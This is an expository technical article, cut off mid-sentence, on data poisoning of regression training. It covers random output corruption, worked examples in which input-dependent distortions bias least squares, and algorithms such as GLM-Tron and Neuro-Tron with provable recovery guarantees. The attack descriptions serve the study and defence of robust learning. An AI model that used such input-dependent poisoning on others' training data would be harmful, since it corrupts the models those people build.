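# Random corruption of training outputs, and when the true model can still be recovered

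## How the attack works and what recovery means

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict an output y from an input x using training examples, which are pairs (x, y). For example, x might be a list of facts about a used car, and y its sale price. The person training the model chooses a family of functions f(x; w), where each setting of the numbers w, called parameters or weights, gives one function. They then search for weights whose predictions are close to the outputs in the training set. The usual measure of closeness is squared loss, the average of (y − f(x; w))² over the examples.

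The simplest family is linear, f(x; w) = wᵀx, which multiplies each entry of the input by its weight and adds up the results. A ReLU (rectified linear unit, called a "ReLU gate" in some papers) returns the larger of 0 and wᵀx. When wᵀx is negative, the output is 0 and a small change in w does not change it. Many neural networks consist of layers of these units, so people trying to prove results about training a network often start with a single unit.

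In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples so that the model learns the wrong function. The better-known kind of attack adds a small disturbance to an input of a model that has already been trained. In *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack*, Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou (2023) sort the main poisoning attacks on classifiers, whose outputs are categories, into backdoor attacks, which inject specially built examples; clean-label attacks, which corrupt examples without changing their labels; and label flips. They note that regression, where the output is a number, has had much less attention.

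Most of these attackers choose which examples to corrupt. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, the model and its parameter values at every step, and may modify up to n examples of its choice. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who can alter only labels and wants to change how one test point is classified. They prove that measuring a dataset's robustness even to this attack is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Guarantees are easier to prove when the examples the attacker can modify are chosen at random.

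To see how that restriction could arise, suppose a company pays twenty people to price used cars, and a program sends each new description to whichever worker is free. One worker is dishonest. He knows what each car is worth, remembers every description he has seen, and wants the company's model to come out wrong. But he does not choose which cars he prices, and he cannot edit the descriptions. A spot check rejects any price too far from a plausible one, so his lies have to stay small. The company never finds out which prices were his. If the program hands out work evenly, he prices about one car in twenty. But if he works nights, when most of the vans come in, he prices a large share of the vans and hardly any of the sports cars.

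### The attack, step by step

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou define an attack that closely matches this scenario. They assume the data are realizable, meaning that some model in the class, with true parameters w*, produces every uncorrupted output exactly. Each training example then comes about in four steps.

1. The learner draws an input x from a fixed distribution. Its true output is y = f(x; w*).
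2. A coin comes up a = 1 with probability β(x), and a = 0 otherwise. This β(x) is the corruption probability, and it may differ from input to input.
3. If a = 1, the attacker picks an additive distortion ξ, which can be any number with |ξ| ≤ θ*. The number θ* is the distortion bound.
4. The learner receives the input x, unchanged, together with the output v = f(x; w*) + a·ξ.

The attacker is well informed. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020), an earlier version of the work, lets it choose ξ as any function of the true network and all the data so far. However, the attacker works online, responding to each example as it arrives without having the whole training set at the start. It also cannot control the coin tosses. *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm* (Karmakar and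 Mukherjee, 2020), which analyses the same attack on one ReLU unit, assumes that β is a fixed function of the input and that the tosses are uncorrelated.

The learner observes only x and v for each example. Because it does not observe a, it cannot discard the poisoned examples or distinguish an honest output from one that the attacker could have altered but left unchanged (ξ = 0 is allowed). It may also know the bound θ*, which some algorithms require.

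Any wrong output v can be written as y + (v − y), so the only limit on the corrupted value is the bound θ* on the size of the distortion. Label flips are a special case. When y is +1 or −1, the distortion ξ = −2y turns y into −y and always has size 2. An attacker who flips labels is therefore an additive attacker with θ* = 2 who uses only the distortions 0 and −2y.

### How it differs from other kinds of noise

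Ordinary statistical noise is also additive and can also be large. It is harmless because the errors all come from a single distribution with mean zero, independent of the input, so they cancel as the sample grows. According to Karmakar and colleagues, an attack differs because each example's distortion may come from its own distribution, which lets the attacker push consistently in one direction.

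At the other extreme, the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, which learning theorists call nasty noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a nasty attacker as one who sees the entire clean sample of n examples before choosing about ηn of them to corrupt, where η is the noise rate. The paper compares this with malicious noise, in which the attacker gets control of each example independently with probability η. In both models the attacker may change the input as well as the label. The dishonest worker would be a nasty attacker if he could look through the whole queue before choosing his cars, and a malicious one if he kept his random share but could also alter the descriptions.

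How much these extra powers help the attacker depends on how one measures error. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional linear regression example where they prevent recovery of the true weight. A fraction 1 − η of the inputs equal 0, the rest equal 1, and the true weight is either R or −R. Inputs equal to 0 have output 0 under either weight, so only the inputs equal to 1 carry information. An attacker who can choose which η fraction of the outputs to corrupt can corrupt exactly those, and the learner can no longer tell R from −R. Its average squared error on the clean outputs is then at least of order ηR². An attacker confined to random positions would corrupt only about a fraction η of the informative examples. The same paper shows that random positions don't protect the learner if the attacker can alter inputs, because the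 attacker can turn uninformative zeros into ones and attach reversed outputs to them. Anyone seeking recovery without strong conditions on the inputs therefore has good reason to keep both restrictions, random positions and clean inputs.

Blanc and colleagues prove that, for functions with two possible outputs and algorithms that must work on any input distribution, whatever can be learned efficiently under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error that grows by roughly η. Choosing which examples to corrupt therefore helps the attacker very little in this setting. This result is compatible with the previous finding, despite seeming to contradict part of it, because the two use different measures of error. With two-valued outputs, error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, so an attacker who wipes out a rare η fraction adds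 about η to the error; squared loss multiplies the same damage by R². The equivalence also fails once the input distribution is fixed in advance. For that case, Blanc and colleagues construct learning problems in which efficient algorithms tolerate a rate of malicious noise that exceeds the tolerable nasty rate by any chosen factor, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

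Under Massart noise, the corrupted positions are still random and the inputs are still clean, but a corrupted output may take any value. The attacker chooses the corruption probability β(x) at each input, up to a known limit η below one half. Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos (2022), in *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise*, extended the model from classification to real-valued outputs. Their attacker knows more than the online one, since it sees all the inputs, and which outputs it may corrupt, before it acts. They call an earlier bounded additive model for the ReLU unit "more restrictive" than theirs, which is clearly true of the size of the distortion. But Karmakar and his co-authors let β(x) go up to 1, while the Massart model keeps it below one half, so neither model contains the other.

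In Huber contamination, the attacker gains control of each example with the same probability η, whatever the input, and can then replace it with anything. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change only the outputs, and they also allow ordinary zero-mean noise in the honest outputs. The Huber and Massart models are closer than they may appear, because a Huber attacker can leave some of its examples unchanged and so produce any corruption rate β(x) that is at most η.

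Oblivious corruption is weaker than all of these. The attacker adds errors to the outputs without seeing the inputs, like a worker who types wrong prices without opening the descriptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this is a special case of Massart noise. Blanc and colleagues use "oblivious" differently. Their attacker chooses how to corrupt the data distribution before anyone draws the sample, and the corruption can depend on x in any way.

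### Recovering the parameters and predicting well

A learner under attack can aim for weights w close to the true parameters w*, or for low prediction error, meaning an f(x; w) close to f(x; w*) on typical inputs. In both cases the comparison is with the clean outputs. Chen and colleagues insist on this because the learner can compute only its error on the corrupted outputs, and ordinary least squares would work very well if the aim were to make that error small. A held-out test set does not solve the problem if the same dishonest worker priced part of it.

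Parameters close to the true ones give good predictions. Karmakar and Mukherjee note that, for a ReLU unit, if the distance between w and w* is at most ε, the average squared prediction error is at most ε² times the average squared length of the inputs. For example, if the weights are off by 0.1 and the inputs have average squared length 4, the average squared prediction error is at most 0.04.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee correct parameters. Suppose inputs have two entries and the second is always 0. The weights (2, 0) and (2, 100) then make identical predictions, so no amount of clean data can distinguish them. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises for a ReLU unit if no input falls on the side where the unit is active, because the parameters w* and 2w* then both produce zero on every input. Theorems about parameter recovery therefore always require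 the inputs to spread out in enough directions. Theorems about prediction can omit this condition, and Chen and colleagues prove theirs for arbitrary inputs of bounded length.

Parameter recovery can be approximate or exact. In approximate recovery, the algorithm returns weights within a distance ε of w*, with failure probability at most δ, but ε stays above zero while the attack continues, no matter how many examples arrive. In exact recovery, the algorithm returns w* itself, or gets arbitrarily close to it with enough data, despite the attack. If the attacker can act on every example, approximate recovery is the most one can expect, since the attacker may be able to imitate a different parameter vector throughout.

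### A worked example

The two strengths differ even in a model with a single weight. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the true rule be y = 2x. At both inputs, the coin lands in the attacker's favour with probability β = 0.3. When it does, the attacker adds x to the output, so 2 becomes 3 and −2 becomes −3. Seven in ten examples then satisfy v = 2x, and the other three satisfy v = 3x.

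Least squares picks the w that minimises the average of (v − wx)². The solution is the average of xv divided by the average of x². Here x² is always 1, and xv is 2 for a clean example and 3 for a corrupted one, so

w = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3.

More data will not help, because least squares converges to 2.3. Half of the attacker's distortions are +1 and half are −1, so they average to zero over the whole sample, and a check of whether the outputs were too high or too low overall would find nothing wrong. The estimate is off because the distortions depend on x. If the attacker had added +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, without looking at x, least squares would have converged to 2.

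Least absolute deviations is the same procedure with a different yardstick: it minimises the average of |v − wx|. In the example that average equals

0.7 × |w − 2| + 0.3 × |w − 3|.

This comes to 0.3 at w = 2, 0.42 at w = 2.3, and 0.7 at w = 3. The minimum is at w = 2, the true weight. Increasing w slightly from 2 worsens the fit on 70 per cent of the examples and improves it by the same amount per example on the other 30 per cent, so the overall fit gets worse.

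The two results differ because, for repeated outputs at the same input, squared loss leads to their mean and absolute loss to their median. The mean shifts in proportion to how often the attacker corrupts an output and by how much. If the attacker could add 100 instead of 1, least squares would return 32. The median stays at the true value as long as more than half of the outputs are correct, however large the corruptions are. Diakonikolas and colleagues build their method for exact recovery on this observation about a single input.

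When β rises to 0.5, half the examples satisfy v = 2x and half satisfy v = 3x. The absolute loss is then 0.5 for every w between 2 and 3, so the median no longer identifies the true weight. No other method can identify it either, because if the true weight is 2 and the attacker adds x whenever the coin allows it, the learner receives exactly the same data as if the true weight were 3 and the attacker subtracted x. Chen and colleagues use this symmetry to show why one half is the limit for Huber contamination. They add that even the weaker goal of listing both candidates is computationally hard in high dimensions, although it is easy with one weight.

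Even at β = 0.5, the learner can limit its error. If it answers 2.5, it is off by 0.5 whichever of the two candidate models is true, and it knows this because no distortion can exceed 1. Without a bound on size, the alternative to 2x could have been 1,000,000x. Limiting how often the attacker acts and limiting the size of each distortion therefore protect the learner in different ways. Keeping β(x) below one half can make exact recovery possible against distortions of any size. A bound θ* on their size cannot reduce the error to zero, but in this example it still limits the error when the attacker corrupts half or even all of the data.

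So far β has been the same at both inputs. Let it now be 0.6 at x = +1 and 0 at x = −1, as with the worker on the night shift. The average is still 0.3. For the linear rule, the absolute loss is

½ × (0.4 × |w − 2| + 0.6 × |w − 3|) + ½ × |w − 2| = 0.7 × |w − 2| + 0.3 × |w − 3|,

which is the same expression as before, and least absolute deviations again returns 2. The clean examples at −1 make up for the bad majority at +1.

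A ReLU unit with the same true weight as the linear rule has true outputs of 2 at x = +1 and 0 at x = −1. Every positive w predicts 0 at x = −1, so the examples there, though clean, don't help distinguish w = 2 from w = 3. For positive w, the loss therefore comes only from the examples at x = +1. It equals ½ × (0.4 × |w − 2| + 0.6 × |w − 3|), which is smallest at w = 3. The method returns the attacker's weight even though only three in ten outputs are wrong.

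Diakonikolas and colleagues state a condition that explains both outcomes. Minimising absolute loss recovers the true weights if, for any other weights, the total absolute difference from the true model's predictions is larger over the clean examples than over the corrupted ones. In the linear case, if another weight differs from the true one by a small amount r, the clean total is 0.7|r| per example and the corrupted total is 0.3|r|, so the condition holds. For the ReLU unit, the clean total falls to 0.2|r| because half of the sample no longer responds to w, while the corrupted total is still 0.3|r|, so the condition fails.

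The attack can also work on linear rules. Suppose the first input is +10 instead of +1, β is still 0.6 there and 0 at −1, and the attacker again turns 2x into 3x, which now takes a distortion of 10. A change in w moves the prediction at +10 ten times as much as the prediction at −1, so the corrupted examples outweigh the clean ones by 6 to 5, and least absolute deviations returns 3. The average corruption probability is 0.3 in all of these variants, but they differ in whether the corruption falls on the inputs that matter most for fitting w. Capping β(x) below one half at every input prevents this failure, at least on average over the distribution, because clean examples then outweigh corrupted ones at each input and therefore in total, however much weight each input has. This is why the Massart model limits the largest β(x).

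Even the linear rule's success at β(+1) = 0.6 depends on an assumption about how much the attacker tampered. The same data would arise if the true weight were 3 and the attacker acted with probability 0.4 at +1 and with certainty at −1. Least absolute deviations selects 2 because that explanation requires less tampering in total, but a learner who puts no limit on β(x) cannot prove that the attacker tampered less. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises in finite samples when most inputs lie near zero and have correct outputs, while a few with corrupted outputs lie very far out. Those few can dominate the sample's absolute loss even though β(x) is below one half everywhere.

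## Training one ReLU unit on randomly poisoned outputs

In the one-weight example, least squares gave the wrong weight because the attacker's distortions depended on the input. Karmakar and Mukherjee train a single ReLU unit under the same coin-tossing attack, using two algorithms related to least squares, and analyze how much damage the attacker can do. GLM-Tron, the older algorithm, needs almost no assumptions about the inputs, but its guarantee covers only predictions. Their own algorithm discards every example with a small output and recovers w* itself, up to an error that grows with the frequency and size of the distortions.

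### GLM-Tron

The usual way to train a ReLU unit is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For squared loss, an example (x, v) moves w in the direction (v − wᵀx)x if wᵀx is positive, and has no effect otherwise. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck even on clean data. Suppose x is +1 or −1, the true weight is 2, and training starts at w = −1. At x = +1 the unit outputs 0 instead of 2, but a small change in w doesn't change the output, so the example has no effect. At x = −1 the unit outputs 1 instead of 0, so w rises towards 0 but, with ordinary step sizes, never passes it, and the trained model predicts 0 everywhere.

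Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, proposed GLM-Tron, which lets every example count. It starts at w = 0. At each step it takes the gap between each observed output and the current prediction, multiplies the gap by the input, and adds the average over all m examples to the weights:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/m) Σ (v_i − σ(w_tᵀx_i)) x_i.

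Here σ is the function that turns wᵀx into an output, such as the ReLU. If the example has equal numbers of +1s and −1s, GLM-Tron moves w from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.

Kakade and colleagues assumed that outputs are correct on average at every input, which rules out an attacker who consistently pushes outputs in one direction. They track the distance from w_t to the true weights. While the predictions are poor, each step brings the weights substantially closer. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the predictions must become good within a limited number of steps.

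Karmakar and Mukherjee keep this argument and change the assumption. In their version, each output may differ from the true one by anything up to θ, and the attacker may choose the differences with full knowledge of the sample. The inputs must have length at most 1, and σ must be non-decreasing with slope below 2. For a ReLU unit, they prove that GLM-Tron reaches weights whose average squared error on the training inputs, measured against the clean outputs, is below

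ε + θ² + 4θ‖w*‖,

where ‖w*‖ is the length of w* and ε is any positive number the learner picks. They print the number of steps as at most ‖w*‖/ε, but their proof gives ‖w*‖²/ε: the squared distance to w* starts at ‖w*‖² and falls by at least ε at every step until the error is small enough.

This bound is useful only when θ is small. A model that predicts 0 everywhere has an average squared error of at most ‖w*‖², and the bound is lower than that only if θ is below about 0.24‖w*‖. The bound also does not depend on how often the attacker acts. A lemma in the same paper makes it easy to include that frequency, because the distortions enter the proof only through the length of the average of ξ_i x_i. If the attacker corrupted a share p of the examples, that length is at most pθ, so pθ can replace θ throughout the bound. With ‖w*‖ = 1, θ = 0.5 and one example in twenty corrupted, the bound falls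 from 2.25 to about 0.1, leaving out ε.

Probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the best possible fit to arbitrary outputs, even for one ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) cites strong evidence for this and aims instead for an error within a constant factor of the best. Newer algorithms also build on GLM-Tron's update. *Nearly Optimal Differentially Private ReLU Regression* (2025) caps the length of each update and adds random noise to limit what the trained weights reveal about any one example, and Neuro-Tron adapts the update to two-layer networks.

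### Discarding the small outputs

Because GLM-Tron's guarantee puts no condition on how the inputs spread out, it cannot locate w*. For that, Karmakar and Mukherjee use a different algorithm. At each step the learner draws a batch of b fresh examples, throws away those with observed output v ≤ θ*, and moves the weights by

w_{t+1} = w_t + s · (1/b) Σ (v_i − w_tᵀx_i) x_i,

where the sum runs over the examples it kept and s is a fixed step size. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, has almost the same update. The difference is that SGD uses the examples where its current weights give w_tᵀx > 0, so a bad starting point can make it ignore exactly the examples it needs. The thresholded algorithm looks at the observed output, which doesn't depend on the current weights.

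The threshold works because the attacker can change an output by at most θ*. If v is above θ*, the true output must be above 0, so the unit is on its sloping side and the true output equals w*ᵀx. Every example the learner keeps therefore has the form v = w*ᵀx + aξ, and the ReLU problem has become linear regression with some distorted outputs. What the attacker can do to an example depends on w*ᵀx:

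| w*ᵀx | If the output is honest | If the attacker gets the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | the learner discards it | the learner still discards it |
| above 0, up to θ* | the learner discards it | the attacker can raise v and get it kept |
| above θ*, up to 2θ* | the learner keeps it | the attacker can lower v and get it discarded |
| above 2θ* | the learner keeps it | the attacker can distort it but cannot remove it |

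Selecting training examples by their outputs is normally risky, because a cut-off on v would favour examples with positive noise and so bias the regression. Here the uncorrupted outputs have no noise, so the cut-off can cause bias only if the attacker has corrupted some outputs.

The learner has to know θ*. In the car company example, the learner would need to know the largest lie the spot check lets through, and would then train only on prices above that amount. If it sets the threshold too high, it loses data, but every price it keeps still comes from the linear part. If it sets the threshold too low, it may keep examples whose true output is 0 and fit a straight line to them. The step size in the theorem also depends on properties of the input distribution and the attack that a real learner would have to estimate or find by trial.

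### The guarantee

Without an attack (θ* = 0), the algorithm recovers w* exactly in the limit. Karmakar and Mukherjee assume that the average of ‖x‖⁴ is finite and that the inputs with w*ᵀx > 0 vary in every direction. With a suitable step size and any starting point w₁, the weights are then within ε of w* with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of steps of order

log(‖w₁ − w*‖² / (ε²δ)).

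The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so extra accuracy takes few extra steps. In the one-weight example with clean data, one example per step and s = 1, the average squared distance from the true weight halves at every step. Starting from a weight of 0, 19 steps are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, and 7 more bring ε down to 0.001. According to Karmakar and Mukherjee, earlier guarantees for SGD on one ReLU unit generally needed a number of examples that grows like a power of 1/ε, unless the inputs were Gaussian.

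With an attack, the guarantee depends on two quantities. The first measures the attacker's opportunity:

β₁ = the average of β(x)·‖x‖ over the input distribution, counting inputs with w*ᵀx ≤ 0 as zero.

The other, λ₁(θ*), measures how much information the attacker cannot remove. It depends only on the inputs that the learner is sure to keep, which are those with w*ᵀx > 2θ*. It is the smallest average of (pᵀx)² over the input distribution, among all directions p of length 1, when every other input counts as zero. Equivalently, it is the least eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, computed the same way. If it is zero, the inputs sure to be kept provide no information about w* in some direction.

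Provided λ₁(θ*) > 0 and the moments exist, the algorithm again comes within ε of w* with probability at least 1 − δ after a logarithmic number of steps. But ε and δ can no longer both be as small as the learner likes. Karmakar and Mukherjee state the limit as

ε²δ = β₁² · Kθ*² / (2λ₁(θ*) − 1/K),

where K is any number that makes the denominator positive. The right-hand side is smallest at K = 1/λ₁(θ*), where it equals (β₁θ*/λ₁(θ*))². Taking square roots gives a simpler form of the limit:

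ε√δ = β₁θ* / λ₁(θ*).

Strictly, the proof requires ε√δ to be slightly larger than this, and the learner must take smaller steps to get closer. The limit doesn't depend on the number of examples or the batch size. It goes to zero if the attacks become rare enough or the distortions small enough.

These conditions on the inputs are weaker than the Gaussian assumption common in the literature. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, assume Gaussian inputs but handle a much stronger attacker, who corrupts a constant fraction of the inputs as well as the outputs. They recover the weights of many models whose output is a non-monotonic function of wᵀx.

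### Why the error stops shrinking

The proof follows the squared distance between w_t and w* through one step. Write r for the difference w_t − w*. On an example that the learner keeps, the gap between observed output and prediction is

v − w_tᵀx = aξ − rᵀx.

When the learner moves the weights along this gap times x, the squared distance ‖r‖² changes by

−2s(rᵀx)² + 2s·aξ·rᵀx + a term of order s².

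The first part always pulls the weights towards w*. On average over the kept examples, (rᵀx)² is at least λ₁(θ*)‖r‖², because the learner always keeps inputs with w*ᵀx > 2θ*. The second part, the attacker's contribution, is non-zero only when the coin allows an attack, and its average is at most 2sβ₁θ*‖r‖. The third part is negligible if the steps are small.

The pull towards w* is thus proportional to the square of the distance, while the attacker's push is proportional to the distance. Far from w*, the pull is stronger and the distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the number of steps is only logarithmic. Close to w*, the push can be stronger. The two are equal when λ₁(θ*)‖r‖² = β₁θ*‖r‖, at a distance of β₁θ*/λ₁(θ*), which is the error floor.

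To turn this into a bound on averages, Karmakar and Mukherjee split the attacker's term with the inequality 2β₁θ*‖r‖ ≤ Kβ₁²θ*² + ‖r‖²/K, which is where K comes from. If X_t is the average of ‖w_t − w*‖² over all the random draws, the result is

X_{t+1} ≤ (1 − s(2λ₁(θ*) − 1/K) + s²c) · X_t + sKβ₁²θ*² + s²c′,

where c and c′ are constants. For small s the factor in front of X_t is below 1, so the effect of the starting point dies away. The added terms come back at every step, and X_t settles at a level where the shrinkage balances them.

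Markov's inequality completes the proof. If a non-negative quantity has average ε²δ, it exceeds ε² with probability at most δ. So once X_t falls to ε²δ, the weights are within ε of w* with probability at least 1 − δ.

In some cases the attacker can keep the learner's error at the floor. Take x = ±1 and a true weight of 2 again, with θ* = 0.5, and let the attacker add 0.5 at x = +1 whenever the coin flip permits it, which happens with probability 0.3. The learner discards every example at x = −1. At x = +1 it sees 2 with probability 0.7 and 2.5 with probability 0.3, so with small steps it settles near the mean, 2.15. Here β₁ is 0.15 and λ₁(θ*) is 0.5, so the floor is 0.15 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.15, which equals the error the attacker causes.

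The factor √δ comes from Markov's inequality, not from the attack. A guarantee that holds with probability 0.99 allows an error of ten times the floor. A learner with enough data could do better by running the algorithm many times on fresh examples. Each run has an error of at most about twice the floor with probability at least three quarters. If the learner returns a run that lies within four times the floor of more than half of all the runs, its error is at most about six times the floor, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of runs.

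### Inputs on a square

Karmakar and Mukherjee illustrate their condition with two-entry inputs spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in each entry, and w* = (−1, 1). The true output is then x₂ − x₁ when that is positive, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The learner is sure to keep only the inputs with x₂ − x₁ > 2θ*, which form a triangle in one corner of the square. For θ* between 0 and 1, integrating over this triangle gives

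λ₁(θ*) = (1 − θ*)⁴ / 6.

At θ* = 0, λ₁ is 1/6, as in the paper. The paper also gives λ₁(1) = 1/96, but that is the value at θ* = 1/2. At θ* = 1 the triangle shrinks to a point, so λ₁ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

The fourth power makes the guarantee weaken quickly. As θ* grows, the triangle shrinks towards the corner (−1, 1), where the inputs all point in nearly the same direction as w*. These inputs determine the length of w* quite well but hardly constrain its direction.

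If β is the same at every input, β₁ is about 0.383β. With δ = 0.1, the theorem gives these errors:

| θ* | Share of inputs sure to be kept | λ₁(θ*) | ε at β = 0.01 | ε at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 28% | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.010 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | none | none |

The length of w* is 1.41, so a learner who ignored the data and answered (0, 0) would be off by 1.41. At θ* = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the theorem's error bound is four times as large. For this θ*, the bound falls below 1.41 only if β is below about 2.4 per cent. At θ* = 0.1, the bound would be about 1.1 even if the attacker acted on every example.

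At θ* = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an attacker can do much less damage than that. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, where the distortion depends only on the input, and the steps are small, the weights settle near the least-squares fit to the kept examples. λ₁(θ*) allows for an attacker who removes every input with a true output between 0.5 and 1, but he can corrupt only one in ten of them. The uncorrupted nine tenths of the inputs with true outputs above 0.5 hold about 4.5 times as much information in the weakest direction as λ₁(0.5) does. The attacker's push is also smaller than β₁θ*, because β₁ counts the full length of each input, while he can push consistently in only one direction. Together, these two facts mean that no fixed rule can move the final weights by more than about 0.26, less than a fifth of the length of w*. The theorem's floor for this case is 1.8, before the allowance for δ.

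### Imitating another unit

Karmakar and Mukherjee argue that in the worst case no algorithm could do much better than theirs. They consider an attacker who acts on every example, so β(x) = 1 everywhere. He picks some other weights w′ and always answers as if they were the true ones, which takes the distortion

ξ = ReLU(w′ᵀx) − ReLU(w*ᵀx).

If every input has norm at most r, this distortion is at most r‖w′ − w*‖. An attacker with distortion bound θ* can therefore imitate a unit with any weights w′ within θ*/r of w*. The learner then receives the same data as it would from an uncorrupted unit with weights w′. Any method that recovers the true weights from clean data will therefore return w′, with an error of up to θ*/r.

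This simple argument applies to a very wide class of algorithms. If λ₁(θ*) is treated as fixed, both this error and the theorem's floor are proportional to θ*, and on that basis Karmakar and Mukherjee call the guarantee optimal up to a constant. But the constant changes with θ* and can be large. On the square, r is 1.41. With θ* = 0.1, the imitation causes an error of 0.07, and the theorem's floor at β = 1 is 0.35, about five times as large. With θ* = 0.5, the error is 0.35 and the floor is 18, about 52 times as large.

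The published argument covers only an attacker who always acts. The symmetry in the one-weight example at β = 0.5 extends the argument to any attack in which β(x) is at least one half everywhere. If a learner cannot tell whether the true weights are w* or w′, its estimate must be off by at least half the distance between them in one of those two cases.

The argument establishes nothing when β is below one half. In the one-weight example with β = 0.3 at x = +1, the thresholded algorithm settles at 2.15, while least absolute deviations returns the true weight of 2. The remaining error there therefore comes from using squared loss and is avoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid it under their own conditions on the data.

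### Simulations

Karmakar and Mukherjee also ran the algorithm on simulated data. Each input had 500 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, the step size was 0.01, and the main setting was θ* = 2, β = 0.5 and batches of 16. They changed one setting at a time and plotted the distance from w_t to w* over time, averaged over several runs. The lowest error the algorithm reached rose gradually as they increased β or θ*, and fell as they increased the batch size.

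These results agree with the theorem, but they are a weak test of it because the simulated attacker is nearly harmless. He adds θ* to the examples in even positions of the batch and subtracts θ* from those in odd positions, regardless of the inputs. Large distortions that alternate in sign mostly cancel, like ordinary noise, and they cancel better in a larger batch. They fail to cancel only when the threshold causes the learner to discard examples of one sign and keep those of the other. If the true output is 4 or less, an example with 2 subtracted falls to the threshold or below and is discarded, while one with 2 added is kept. A serious attacker would choose the sign according to the input, as in the one-weight example. The theorem's guarantee is also weak in this setting, because with 500 entries β₁ is so large that the floor is at least 22 for any w*.

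When Karmakar and Mukherjee repeated the experiments on β and θ* with ordinary SGD, the curves looked very similar. They conjecture that their algorithm closely approximates SGD, for which nobody had proved a comparable guarantee under attack. If that were true in general, the theorem would give some insight into SGD, which is the method people actually use.

The close match that Karmakar and Mukherjee observed may owe a good deal to their choice of Gaussian inputs. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron* (2023) later compared SGD with GLM-Tron, which, unlike SGD, also learns from examples where the current weights wrongly predict 0. On noiseless data with 1,024-entry inputs from a Bernoulli distribution, SGD got stuck at a constant error even with the best of seven step sizes, while GLM-Tron's error fell almost to zero. GLM-Tron also did better on Gaussian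 inputs, but SGD did not get stuck there in the same way.

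## Training two-layer networks with the Neuro-Tron algorithm

The thresholded algorithm depends on the fact that a single ReLU unit must be active, or on its sloping side, if the observed output is above θ*. In a network of ten units, a large output shows only that at least one unit is active, so the learner cannot turn the problem into linear regression by discarding examples with small outputs. Neuro-Tron, Karmakar and colleagues' algorithm for two-layer networks, instead keeps every example and relies on the inputs being symmetric, which means that x and −x are equally likely.

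They present their result as the first provably robust training algorithm for a class of finite-width neural networks under data poisoning. In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) had proved that SGD can withstand poisoning in two-layer ReLU networks that are wide enough. Neuro-Tron's guarantee holds at any width, even for one unit, but requires all the units to share the same weights.

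### One filter shared by every unit

The network has k units and outputs their average:

f_w(x) = (1/k) · [σ(wᵀA₁x) + … + σ(wᵀA_k x)].

Each matrix A_i turns the input x into a list of numbers the same length as w. The function σ is a leaky ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and αz when z is negative. With α = 0 it is the ordinary ReLU. The learner knows α and all the matrices, so it only has to find w. Engineers call w a filter because every unit applies the same w to its own part of the input.

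A single ReLU unit is the case where k = 1, α = 0 and A₁ is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. A convolutional layer with one filter also belongs to the class. For example, if x lists 11 consecutive sensor readings and w has two entries, the first unit computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), the second computes σ(w₁x₂ + w₂x₃), and so on up to the tenth. Each A_i selects two neighbouring readings. The matrices of a convolution have exactly one 1 in each row, at most one 1 in each column, and zeros elsewhere, but Karmakar and colleagues also allow many other matrices.

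The class is still much narrower than two-layer networks in general. The sensor network has ten units but only two unknowns, whereas in a general two-layer network each unit has its own weights and training also adjusts how the network combines the units' outputs.

Some choices of matrices make recovery impossible even on clean data. If a network has two ReLU units and A₂ = −A₁, its output is ½|wᵀA₁x|, which is the same for w and −w. The theorem rules out such cases with a condition on the average of the matrices, Ā = (1/k)(A₁ + … + A_k), which is zero in this example.

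### The update

Before training, the learner picks a starting point, a step size s and a fixed matrix M of the same shape as the A_i. Each step then has four parts.

1. The learner draws a batch of b fresh inputs and receives their outputs v_i, some of them corrupted.
2. For each example it computes the gap between the observed output and the current prediction, v_i − f_w(x_i).
3. It multiplies each gap by the input x_i and averages the results over the batch.
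4. It multiplies this average by M, which turns it into a list as long as w, and adds s times the result to w.

In one line,

w_{t+1} = w_t + s · M · (1/b) Σ (v_i − f_{w_t}(x_i)) x_i.

SGD on the squared loss computes the same gaps. But where Neuro-Tron multiplies the gap by Mx, SGD multiplies it by

(1/k) · [σ′(wᵀA₁x) A₁x + … + σ′(wᵀA_k x) A_k x],

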